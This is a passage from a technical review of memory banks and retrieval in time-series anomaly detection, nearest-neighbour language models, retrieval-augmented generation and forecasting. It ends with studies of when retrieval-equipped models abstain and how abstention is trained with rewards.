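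PaAno would therefore miss most of a long level shift like the one in the pump example. A patch that contains the jump is unusual and should score highly, but a patch entirely at 35 degrees looks just like one at 20. If the shift lasts 1,000 readings and the rhythm stays the same, only the first 95 and last 95 readings belong to any patch that contains a jump, so PaAno could flag at most 19% of the fault.

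PaAno did much worse without normalisation, which Park and Kang use to make the encodings robust to changes in operating conditions. One likely reason is that many level changes in the benchmark are evidently harmless. Another is that a large constant level can hide differences in shape. For example, the cosine distance between the rising patch (101, 102, 103) and the falling patch (103, 102, 101) is about 0.0001 when measured directly on the raw readings, but 2, the maximum, after normalisation.

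This complicates Yoon and colleagues' argument for MOMEMTO's memory, which relies largely on level shifts that MOMENT reproduced. On OPPORTUNITY, the human-activity data in which level matters, PaAno's AUC-PR was 27.6%, compared with 77.2% for MOMEMTO. PaAno's average score over the whole benchmark was still about ten points higher than MOMEMTO's.

Park and Kang's breakdown lists 27 OPPORTUNITY series in the evaluation set, which allows a closer estimate of how much that dataset contributed to MOMEMTO's gain. If the published OPPORTUNITY scores come from the same runs as the overall averages, these series account for about 5.6 of the 6.8 points gained in AUC-PR. The average gain on the other 323 series would then be only about 1.3 points. The memory, or some other change that lets the model detect level shifts, helped a great deal on a small part of the benchmark and little elsewhere.

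A detector can take account of the level without letting it dominate the distance. Zhang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *PAI*, found that the encodings used by distance-based time-series detectors are often blind to amplitude, and developed a way to preserve that information. Adding PAI raised PaAno's score from 53 to 58, so amplitude can help when it supplements the comparison of shapes. Someone must still decide how much weight to give a change of level, because identical readings can come from a failing bearing or from a new setting.

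### How many examples to keep

A full memory bank can be large. RAD's bank for MVTec AD is 32.6 gigabytes, but using a representative subset of 0.37 gigabytes lowered RAD's AUC-PR for locating defects only from 75.6 to 73.9. PaAno performed equally well with 1% or 20% of the training patches. TimeRep still passed on more than 75% of series when it stored at most 1,000 encodings for each.

Normal data are often repetitive, which explains why so few examples can be enough. TimeRep chooses its subset by repeatedly adding the encoding farthest from those already selected. If every original encoding ends up within a distance $r$ of a selected one, then for any input $x$

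$$d_{\text{full}}(x) \;\le\; d_{\text{subset}}(x) \;\le\; d_{\text{full}}(x) + r$$

Compression can therefore raise a score by at most $r$ and never lower it. Any fault that scores above the threshold with the full bank will still do so with the compressed bank, but the higher scores may cause false alarms.

This selection method tends to keep rare normal events, such as the pump's yearly flush with cold water, because they lie far from everything else. For the same reason, it keeps any fault that has slipped into the training data. PaAno's clustering favours typical patches, so it may drop the flush, but it is also less likely to keep a fault.

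### Updating the bank without storing faults

When a machine's normal behaviour changes, operators can add new examples to the bank and leave the model's weights alone. The new examples take effect immediately. But every addition also makes the detector more tolerant. If bank $B'$ contains everything in bank $B$ and more, then for every input

$$S_{B'}(x) \le S_B(x)$$

Adding an example to the memory can only reduce an input's distance to its nearest neighbours or leave it unchanged. This improves the ranking if the scores of normal inputs fall by more than those of faults. Otherwise, it can make detection worse.

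*When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) observed a similar effect in autoencoders that kept learning during testing. The study used the true labels so that the models learned only from normal readings. On the PUMP dataset, detection improved because the scores of high-scoring normal readings fell more than those of low-scoring anomalies. On Daphnet, the models reconstructed normal readings better, but the scores of anomalies also fell substantially and detection got worse. These models updated their weights rather than a memory bank, so the result applies to memory banks only by analogy.

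Real systems do not have the true labels. TimeRep adds a new encoding whenever its distance to the nearest stored one exceeds the 80th percentile of such distances in the training data. It does not check that the new encoding is normal, so it can store faults, which are the inputs most likely to look new. After it stores a fault's first window, the next window, shifted by a single reading, will probably find a close match and get a low score. The bank will also already contain the fault if it returns a month later.

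Han and Lee's test could not reveal this weakness because each series has only one anomaly, and a detector passes if its highest score falls anywhere near that anomaly. Detecting the start of the anomaly is therefore enough. Updating helped TimeRep pass on five more of the 250 series, but the effect on long or repeated faults remains untested.

The opposite rule would add only inputs that score below the alarm threshold. This would keep out obvious faults and let the bank follow a slow drift, such as a pump that warms up with the seasons. But if a bearing wore out just as slowly, its readings would also pass the check and gradually become part of the normal data. After a sudden change to a legitimate new setting, the new readings would never be added, because every one would trigger an alarm.

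Park and Kang suggest a queue that adds recent normal patches and discards the oldest, but someone or something must again establish that the patches are normal. Also, if the queue covers only the past three months, the pump's yearly flush will look new every time. An engineer could avoid both problems by confirming new settings before the system stores them and by protecting rare but legitimate events from deletion.

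## Memories that supply missing information

A detector with a memory bank uses its stored examples only to measure distance, but a language model that lacks a fact, such as a poet's birthplace, needs the memory to supply it. Engineers have two main ways to do this. They can compute a separate prediction from the memory and mix it with the model's, or they can add retrieved material to the model's input and let the model make a single prediction.

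### Mixing two predictions

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. The system builds its memory by running a pretrained model once over a collection of text, without changing the model's weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it stores the token and the model's encoding of the text before it, so a collection of 103 million tokens produces 103 million entries.

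To predict the next token, the system encodes the current text and finds the nearest stored encodings, 1,024 of them in the original experiments. Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbours get larger shares. If neighbour $i$ lies at distance $d_i$ and was followed by token $y_i$, the memory's probability for token $y$ is

$$p_{\text{memory}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j}}$$

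The system then mixes this with the model's own probability, using a weight $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(y) = a\, p_{\text{memory}}(y) + (1-a)\, p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

Suppose the text is "The poet was born in" and the right continuation is "Denmark". The model gives "Denmark" a probability of 0.05, and the memory gives it 0.8. With $a = 0.25$, the mixture gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2375.

The right word is now almost five times as likely, but the system may still answer wrongly. If the model gives "Iceland" 0.40 and the memory gives it 0.10, the mixture gives "Iceland" 0.325, which is still the highest. For the right word $y$ to overtake a wrong word $w$, the memory's preference has to outweigh the model's:

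$$p_{\text{memory}}(y) - p_{\text{memory}}(w) \;>\; \frac{1-a}{a}\,\big(p_{\text{model}}(w) - p_{\text{model}}(y)\big)$$

At $a = 0.25$, the memory changes the model's prediction only if its lead is more than three times the model's. Here the leads are 0.70 and 0.35, so the prediction stays the same.

Most tests of kNN-LM report perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity improves whenever the right token becomes more probable, even if the model still ranks a wrong token higher.

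### When the nearest match is far away

The memory converts distances into shares with the same softmax as the lookups described earlier, so it also loses any indication that a search found nothing relevant. Two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two at distances 101 and 102. With a fixed $a$ of 0.25, the memory gets a quarter of the weight in the prediction in both cases. This flaw does the most harm on unfamiliar inputs, which are the most likely to have only distant neighbours and for which a warning would be most useful.

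Squaring the distances, as Khandelwal and colleagues did in their main experiments, can even make the memory put more weight on a bad match than on a good one. If two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.5, their squared distances are 1 and 2.25, and the nearer one gets 78% of the weight. If they are at 10 and 10.5, their squared distances are 100 and 110.25, and the nearer one gets over 99.99%.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) finds that tuning a temperature, which divides all the distances, is crucial to good results. A temperature of 10 would reduce that 99.99% to 74%, but it would not show that both neighbours are far away.

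One possible repair is to add an artificial "no match" entry at a fixed distance and give its share of the vote to the model. With the entry at distance 3, neighbours at 1 and 2 would keep 91% of the vote between them, while irrelevant neighbours at 101 and 102 would lose practically all of it. But the system would then fall back on the model's own guess. To turn a missing match into a warning, designers would also have to make the system abstain when the "no match" share is high.

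### New domains and few examples

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the memory with three kinds of store. Lower perplexity is better.

| Training text | Stored text | Test text | Perplexity, model alone | Perplexity, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 103 million tokens | The same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
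| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the first row, the store holds only text that the model was trained on, so the improvement cannot come from new information. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* recovers 55% of such a gain without retrieval, by combining two of the model's internal encodings. A fall in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a memory has supplied information the model lacked.

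The other two rows are better evidence because the store adds text the model had not seen. In the second row, the small model with a large store beat a model trained on all 3 billion tokens, which scored 15.17. In the third, the memory closed 63% of the gap between the Wikipedia model and one trained on books. The best value of $a$ was 0.25 for familiar text and 0.65 for the new domain, so a weight tuned on familiar inputs would give the memory too little influence on unfamiliar ones.

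The store has to match the domain of the text being predicted. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested Llama 3 8B with two stores, one of Wikipedia text, news and reviews, and the other of mathematics textbooks. On Wikipedia text, the general store lowered perplexity from 9.70 to 9.32, while the mathematics store raised it to 10.37. On textbooks, the mathematics store lowered perplexity from 5.36 to 5.22, while the general store raised it to 6.03. They tried only values of $a$ from 0.1 to 0.3, so the memory always affected the predictions, even when its contents were irrelevant. The matching store lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 4%, compared with 14% in 2019, although the two stores differ.

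Khandelwal and colleagues inspected cases by hand and concluded that the memory helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. However, *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, which GPT-2 had not trained on, and found that the memory made predictions of rare tokens worse. One likely reason is that a token that occurs ten times in the store can supply at most ten of the 1,024 neighbours. Rare facts can still benefit because they often consist of common words, such as "Denmark" in a fact about an obscure poet.

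The same mixing formula can help a classifier that has only a few labelled examples. *Retrieval-augmented Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) stores the encoding and label of each example, then uses the labels of the nearest ones to help classify a new input. With four examples per class, the system averaged 67.6% on nine language tasks, compared with 65.1% for the best competing method. On photographs of aircraft, it led by 10.5 points with one example per class, but by only 1.8 points with two, over a method that learns from the same examples without a store.

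Their system also did slightly better in a new domain. After training on 16 film reviews per class, it classified customer reviews with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the next-best method. The store contained only film reviews, so it supplied no information about the new domain. Chen and colleagues also use the memory during training and in the model's input, so mixing explains only part of these gains. Their language tests used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, so the results may be weak evidence about current models.

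### Better predictions without better answers

Geng and colleagues then tested whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. The memory slightly improved accuracy on simple classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but slightly reduced it on most tasks that require reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in percent. For the last column, they put the test questions and answers into the store, so the right answer was always among the neighbours.

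| Task | Model alone | With general store | Right answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.7 | 44.3 | not tested |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the memory significantly hurts reasoning. Most of the losses are two points or less, so their results are better evidence that the memory does not help reasoning than that it does serious harm.

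The last column is more striking. On Natural Questions, perplexity fell from 113 to 9, yet the system still answered more than half the questions wrongly. This is partly because, at weights between 0.1 and 0.3, the memory's lead for the right word must be 2.3 to 9 times as large as the model's lead for the wrong one. Raising $a$ is not a solution either. The best weight Geng and colleagues found for OpenBookQA and HotpotQA with the general store was close to zero, which amounts to ignoring the memory.

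When asked which actor starred in "Stargate SG-1" and also appeared as a guest in "Twin Peaks", the model alone correctly named Don S. Davis. The memory found sentences about the cast of "Stargate SG-1", and the mixture named Michael Shanks, who fits only the first half of the question. In another case, the model alone correctly counted 11 musical instruments in a list. The memory found unrelated sentences that ended in numbers, and the answer changed to 10.

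The models in this study had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and current models reason much better. But part of the obstacle is the formula, which adds up the neighbours' votes for the next token and cannot combine a fact from one neighbour with a fact from another. *kNNProxy* (2026) still describes the method as useful for recurring patterns and less useful for multi-step reasoning.

Storage is another drawback. According to *MLP Memory* (2025), a store for the 103-million-token Wikipedia collection takes nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest GPT-2. *MLP Memory* replaces the store with a small network trained to imitate the search. This saves space but puts the knowledge back into weights, where developers can no longer correct a fact by deleting an entry.

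### Adding documents to the input

Retrieval-augmented generation adds retrieved text to the model's input instead of using the voting formula. Engineers split the documents into passages and index them by their words or encodings, and the system adds the passages that best match the question. The model can therefore connect facts from two passages or ignore an irrelevant one.

A simple system of this kind still discards the similarity score. It gives the model the text of the best passage it finds, however poor the match. Unlike the mixing formula, though, the model can at least use the text to assess whether the passage is relevant.

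*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured which questions benefit from retrieval. It used PopQA, the set of 14,000 questions mentioned earlier, which mostly cover little-known facts. The researchers made these questions from entries in the Wikidata database, using templates such as "Who was the director of" a given film. They used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Their system added the best paragraph from Wikipedia to each question.

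Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 alone was right only 19% of the time. A much smaller model with 2.7 billion weights did better than that when it had a retrieved paragraph. On well-known subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval. Over all questions, the results for GPT-3 were:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
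| **Right without retrieval** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong without retrieval** | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of seven percentage points. The new errors occurred mostly when the retrieved paragraph did not contain the right answer.

These figures also show when retrieval is worth using. It corrected 17 of every 66 wrong answers, or 26%, and spoiled 10 of every 34 right ones, or 29%. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right on its own, and these two rates stay constant, retrieval raises accuracy when

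$$0.26\,(1-p) > 0.29\,p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < 0.47$$

In practice the rates vary with the question, but the calculation shows why retrieval suits facts that the model probably does not know. Mallen and colleagues applied this idea by retrieving only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. Their best system, which also used background text written by GPT-3, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike.

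Page views are an imperfect guide to what a model knows. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, counted how often Wikipedia mentions a subject together with the relation in the question, such as a person and their education. They tested ten models, up to GPT-4, on 14,837 questions. Retrieval again helped with rare combinations. For example, GPT-3.5 wrongly placed the novelist Ellen Litman at Stanford, but gave the University of Pittsburgh when it had a passage about her education. But for well-known facts about obscure subjects, the larger models' recall was more accurate than the search. Using both frequencies to decide when to retrieve improved performance by up to 10.1%.

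Newer models can recall more rare facts without retrieval. In the 2026 tests by Zong and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 mini answered about 46% of PopQA questions correctly without documents, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 56%. GPT-3 answered 35% without documents and at best 46.5% with selective retrieval. The studies may differ in how they selected questions and marked answers, but small models now appear to recall about as much on their own as GPT-3 could with retrieval.

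Retrieval helps when a model's own accuracy on a question is below a certain threshold, so it helps with fewer questions as the model improves. Better search raises the threshold, because it corrects more wrong answers and spoils fewer correct ones. Some questions will still require documents whatever the model, such as those about events after its training or the contents of a company's private files.

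### What forecasters store and retrieve

Retrieval can also help a model predict the next readings in a time series. If the pump's temperature has risen in the same way before, the readings that followed last time may be informative. Two systems add this kind of memory to a pretrained forecaster without changing its weights.

*TimeRAF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) stores windows of 512 readings from 13 datasets covering energy, transport, nature, web traffic, sales and healthcare. The store is small, with 6,159 windows, or about 3.15 million readings. Two small networks encode the input and the stored windows, and the system retrieves the eight windows whose encodings have the highest dot products with that of the input. To train these networks, Zhang and colleagues measure the forecasting error with each retrieved window and train them to rank the most helpful windows highest.

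TimeRAF then combines the input's encoding $x$ with the encoding $c_i$ of each retrieved window, using a small trained network $g$, and adds the average to $x$:

$$x^* = x + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} g(x, c_i)$$

The forecaster, a compact model called TTM, makes its prediction from $x^*$.

Ning, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TS-RAG*, store what happened next as well. Each item consists of 512 readings and the 64 that followed. The system finds the ten stored windows whose encodings are nearest to the input's, and encodes only their continuations. A trained mixing module then compares these with the forecaster's own encoding $e$ and gives each of the 11 a weight:

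$$e^* = e + \sum_{i=0}^{10} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{10} \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $h_0$ comes from the forecaster's own encoding and $h_1$ to $h_{10}$ from the retrieved continuations. The forecaster's output layer turns $e^*$ into a prediction.

Both systems choose matches by similarity and then discard the similarity scores. TimeRAF gives all eight windows equal weight. TS-RAG's mixing module can shift weight towards the forecaster's own encoding if the continuations look implausible, but it does not receive the retrieval distances. The newer *ROAR* (2026) learns how strongly to apply the retrieved correction to each input.

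The gains are modest. TimeRAF lowered TTM's mean squared error by 1% to 5% on six datasets, with an average of 3%. TS-RAG lowered the error of its main backbone, Chronos-Bolt, by an average of 3.5% on seven datasets, and by at most 6.8%, on exchange rates. It lowered MOMENT's error more, by about 7%, but MOMENT with retrieval was still less accurate than Chronos-Bolt without it.

The relevance of the retrieved windows seems to matter in TimeRAF. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with random windows, the error on all six datasets was higher than without retrieval. But some of the gain may not depend on a close match. With 1% of the store, or about 60 windows, TimeRAF kept 70% of its improvement on one dataset of transformer temperatures, but none on electricity consumption. Some of the benefit may come from the extra layers, which trained on about 320 million readings. Zhang and colleagues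 also report the best results for each test dataset, which could account for part of a gain this small.

### Whether the store held the test domain

Both papers describe their forecasts as zero-shot. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines the term as forecasting without re-estimating the model's parameters for the new series. A system can meet that definition while its store contains years of the same series, so the term does not imply that the test data were entirely new to the system.

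TS-RAG's headline results do depend on such a store, at least on the four electricity transformer (ETT) datasets. Its published errors on these datasets are identical to those from a separate test in which the store held the training portion of the same dataset. Ning and colleagues also tried other stores. The table gives the average change in error over the four datasets, calculated from the paper's results. Negative numbers are improvements.

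| Contents of the store | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Training part of the same dataset | −3.0% | −0.9% |
| Many domains | −1.9% | 0.0% |
| A closely related dataset | −1.5% | +0.4% |
| A different domain | −1.0% | +1.1% |

When TS-RAG retrieved from a different domain, its mean absolute error was higher than without retrieval on all four datasets. Its squared error still fell slightly on average, perhaps because retrieval prevented a few large mistakes while making typical forecasts a little worse. TS-RAG's full benefit therefore requires a history of the system it is forecasting, which can supply relevant examples missing from the model's training data.

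TimeRAF's results are more encouraging. Its main store excludes the test datasets, and replacing it with the training part of each test dataset made almost no difference. But the main store includes data on electricity demand, building energy use and solar power, so the ETT and electricity tests used new datasets from a familiar domain. Zhang and colleagues did not test a store with the relevant domain removed.

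Adding retrieved readings directly to the input, as is done with documents in language models, has given mixed results. Ning and colleagues ran RAF, an earlier system of this kind, with Chronos-Bolt and got an average squared error of 0.2045, slightly worse than the 0.2008 of Chronos-Bolt alone. Villa Serna, Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Model-agnostic Retrieval-Augmented Extended Forecasting for time series*, improved RAF's search and the way it joins the retrieved series together. They report that their method matches or beats fine-tuning with less computation, and recommend it for series with little history.

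Newer forecasters have shown larger gains. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) adds external knowledge to Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2 and TTM 2, and reports lower errors for all four on one of the ETT datasets. For Chronos-Bolt, the squared error over 96 steps fell about 7%, from 0.385 to 0.357. Moirai 2's results were less stable, with an error of 0.42 ± 0.14 over the longest forecasts.

None of these forecasting tests measured anomaly detection, where a more accurate forecast can be a disadvantage. Suppose the store contains last year's bearing failure, in which the pump warmed to 35 degrees and stayed there. When the same fault begins again, the system may retrieve that episode and correctly forecast the rise. The forecast then stays close to the readings and the detector raises no alarm, so the retrieved memory has made over-generalisation worse.

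Keeping only normal history in the store would prevent this, and the retrieved continuations would pull the forecast towards normal behaviour, much as a prototype memory is supposed to do. Engineers could instead keep the old failure and label it as a fault, so that a close match would trigger an alarm.

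## When retrieved material makes answers less reliable

For retrieval to prevent confident errors, the store has to hold the answer, the search has to find it, and the model has to use it. If the answer is missing, the model has to abstain instead.

Let $h$ be the share of questions whose answer is in the store, and $f$ the share of those for which the search finds it. Let $u$ be the share of found answers that the model uses correctly. Finally, let $n$ be the share of questions on which the model abstains when the retrieved documents lack the answer. If the model never answers from its own memory and never abstains when it has the answer, then

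$$\text{right} = hfu, \qquad \text{wrong} = hf(1-u) + (1-hf)(1-n)$$

The table gives three invented cases.

| | $h$ | $f$ | $u$ | $n$ | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Better search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Better noticing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% | 10% | 25% |

Improving search adds the most right answers, but making the model better at noticing when its input lacks the answer prevents the most wrong ones. Neither change helps when the input contains the answer and the model misuses it, which causes 7 or 8 wrong answers per 100 questions in every row of the table.

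### Documents that lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates errors caused by the retrieved documents from errors caused by the model. It defines a context as sufficient if the retrieved text contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient.

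This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a running system can apply it. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it on HotpotQA and two other question sets: FreshQA, whose questions are about facts that change over time, and MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts.

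The supplied text often lacked the information needed to answer the question. FreshQA lists web pages that should support each answer, yet only 77% of its questions had sufficient context. For MuSiQue, the figure was 45%, although every question comes with 20 passages chosen in advance. Joren and colleagues cut the text off at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. On HotpotQA, where the system had to search Wikipedia for five passages, about 44% of questions had sufficient context.

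A larger store is more likely to hold the answer but harder to search. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, gave a search system either a few thousand passages per question set or a Wikipedia-sized collection. With the larger collection, accuracy fell from 66% to 47% on MuSiQue and from 89% to 79% on HotpotQA, but barely changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Wrong answers with and without the facts

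On the 115 hand-labelled questions, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. The table shows how five models of 2024 responded, in percent.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
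| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Models can fail even when the retrieved documents contain the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on ten such questions, answering nine wrongly and abstaining on one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on nine, answering two wrongly and abstaining on seven. In the larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to combine facts or do arithmetic with them. In other cases the document contradicted the benchmark's reference answer, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct readings of the text.

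The right half tests the fourth premise. Every model abstained on at least half the questions with insufficient context, but most also gave many wrong answers. With only 52 questions, each one is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Abstention with and without retrieval

Joren and colleagues report that models abstain from answering less often when they are given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Overall accuracy rose at the same time. One explanation they offer is that any added text makes a model more confident.

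A fall in abstention can be appropriate, since a model that now has the answer should give it. These percentages are hard to interpret because Joren and colleagues don't name the question set behind them. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to abstain. But 52% cannot be Claude's overall abstention rate on FreshQA with retrieval, because the published accuracy figures imply that it answered about 64% of those questions correctly, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. The 52% would fit if it covered only the questions with insufficient context.

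Mistral 7B, a small open model, offers a clearer comparison.

| Question set | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, among those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no documents | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% | 68% |
| MuSiQue, with documents | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 83% |
| HotpotQA, no documents | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% | 89% |
| HotpotQA, with documents | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% | 83% |

On MuSiQue, retrieval slightly reduced the number of wrong answers, but the model abstained on a smaller share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. That doesn't prove it became more likely to guess, because the share would also fall if retrieval mostly turned abstentions into right answers and the model handled the remaining questions exactly as before. On HotpotQA, retrieval improved all three outcomes, so retrieved documents do not always suppress abstention.

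### A 2026 model that mostly refuses

Newer models may detect missing answers more often. Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-Plus, a 2026 model, as an agent that could search up to eight times before answering. They took 400 questions from each of three sets and removed the passages that supported the answers. With a standard search that matches both keywords and encodings, the model refused to answer 76.7% of the questions, answered 12.8% wrongly and got 10.5% right.

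The low share of right answers may point to the opposite problem. With no documents, the same model answered 51% of questions from these sets correctly, so after a failed search it probably withheld many answers it knew. Differences in the instructions and samples could account for some of the gap, and some of the 51% may have been lucky guesses. Zeng and colleagues did not report refusals without search, so their test does not show whether retrieval still lowers abstention in 2026 models.

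A search by encodings always returns something, even when no passage contains the answer. LogicalRAG makes failed searches visible by having the model write queries with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases. If the model asks for passages containing both a poet's name and the word "born", and there are none, the search returns nothing. This is a much clearer sign that the answer is missing than five passages about other poets.

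| Search method | Refused | Wrong | Right despite the missing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.767 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| LogicalRAG | 0.828 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

With LogicalRAG, wrong answers fell by about a third, but right answers also fell, by 1.5 per 100 questions. When the store did hold the answers, LogicalRAG and standard search were equally accurate on the Wikipedia-sized collection, at about 72%. On the smaller collections, LogicalRAG scored 78.4% and standard search 80.7%, and on MuSiQue LogicalRAG scored nearly seven points lower. Zeng and colleagues did not count how many of the lost answers were needless refusals. LogicalRAG also needs a capable model to write the queries. With the small Qwen3.5-4B, it was about three points less accurate than standard search on the large collection.

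### Checking sufficiency before answering

Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many right answers. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 49% of questions with insufficient context, and GPT-4o on 60%. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model could guess correctly half the time. In others, the documents supplied one fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film "Claudine's Return" had played in a television series. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles.

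Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with the model's confidence. The model estimates the probability $p$ that its answer is right, and a separate model with 24 billion weights sets $s$ to 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it is not. A logistic regression, fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, turns the two into one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bp + cs)}}$$

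The system abstains when the score falls below a chosen threshold. A high $p$ can make up for insufficient documents, so the system can still give answers the model learned in training.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of HotpotQA questions and left the rest unanswered, the score combining confidence and sufficiency made its answers over 5% more accurate than confidence alone did. For Gemma 2 27B, the gain was over 10% at the strictest settings on HotpotQA, but there was no gain on MuSiQue, where the regression gave sufficiency no weight.

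Another option is to use the model's internal encodings to predict whether a passage answers a question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to do this for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. The unanswerable questions came either with their original passages or with no passage. One original pair combined a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc.

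Training on these near misses raised the AUC-ROC of Qwen's classifier from 0.923 to 0.947. Gemma's started lower, at 0.904, and reached 0.934. When the classifiers decided which answers to withhold, near-miss training raised the F1 score of the delivered answers by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma. The systems kept more correct answers but also let through more answers to unanswerable questions. It remains unclear whether filtering Qwen's answers with the better classifier improved on not filtering them.

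### Training models to abstain

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Mistral 7B to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with documents, and in one version they changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient context. The model then abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples all gave an answer, which may have outweighed the 400 abstentions. When fine-tuned without any "I don't know" examples, the model never abstained.

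Rewards have worked better. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question and learns from the reward for each. An earlier method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, refine these rewards. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the model's confidence, the reward for answering is

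$$r = 2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c-y)^2$$

A wrong answer receives a reward of about −1.05 at 30% confidence and −1.41 at 90%. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If three attempts gave an answer, the reward for abstaining is 0.44 when all three were wrong and −0.44 when all three were right. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it usually gets wrong.

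The next table shows results for LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages per question. The shares are calculated from the scores Zhang and colleagues report.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

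Compared with rewarding only right answers, CalibraRL produced 38 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 23 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The improvement over TruthRL is less impressive, with about seven fewer wrong answers and seven fewer right ones. On this test, the refined rewards made the model more cautious but not clearly better at choosing when to abstain.

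On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 26.3% of questions correctly under CalibraRL, up from 23.9% under TruthRL, and its wrong answers fell from 23.4% to 18.5%. It still abstained on 55% of questions under CalibraRL.

### Distracting passages

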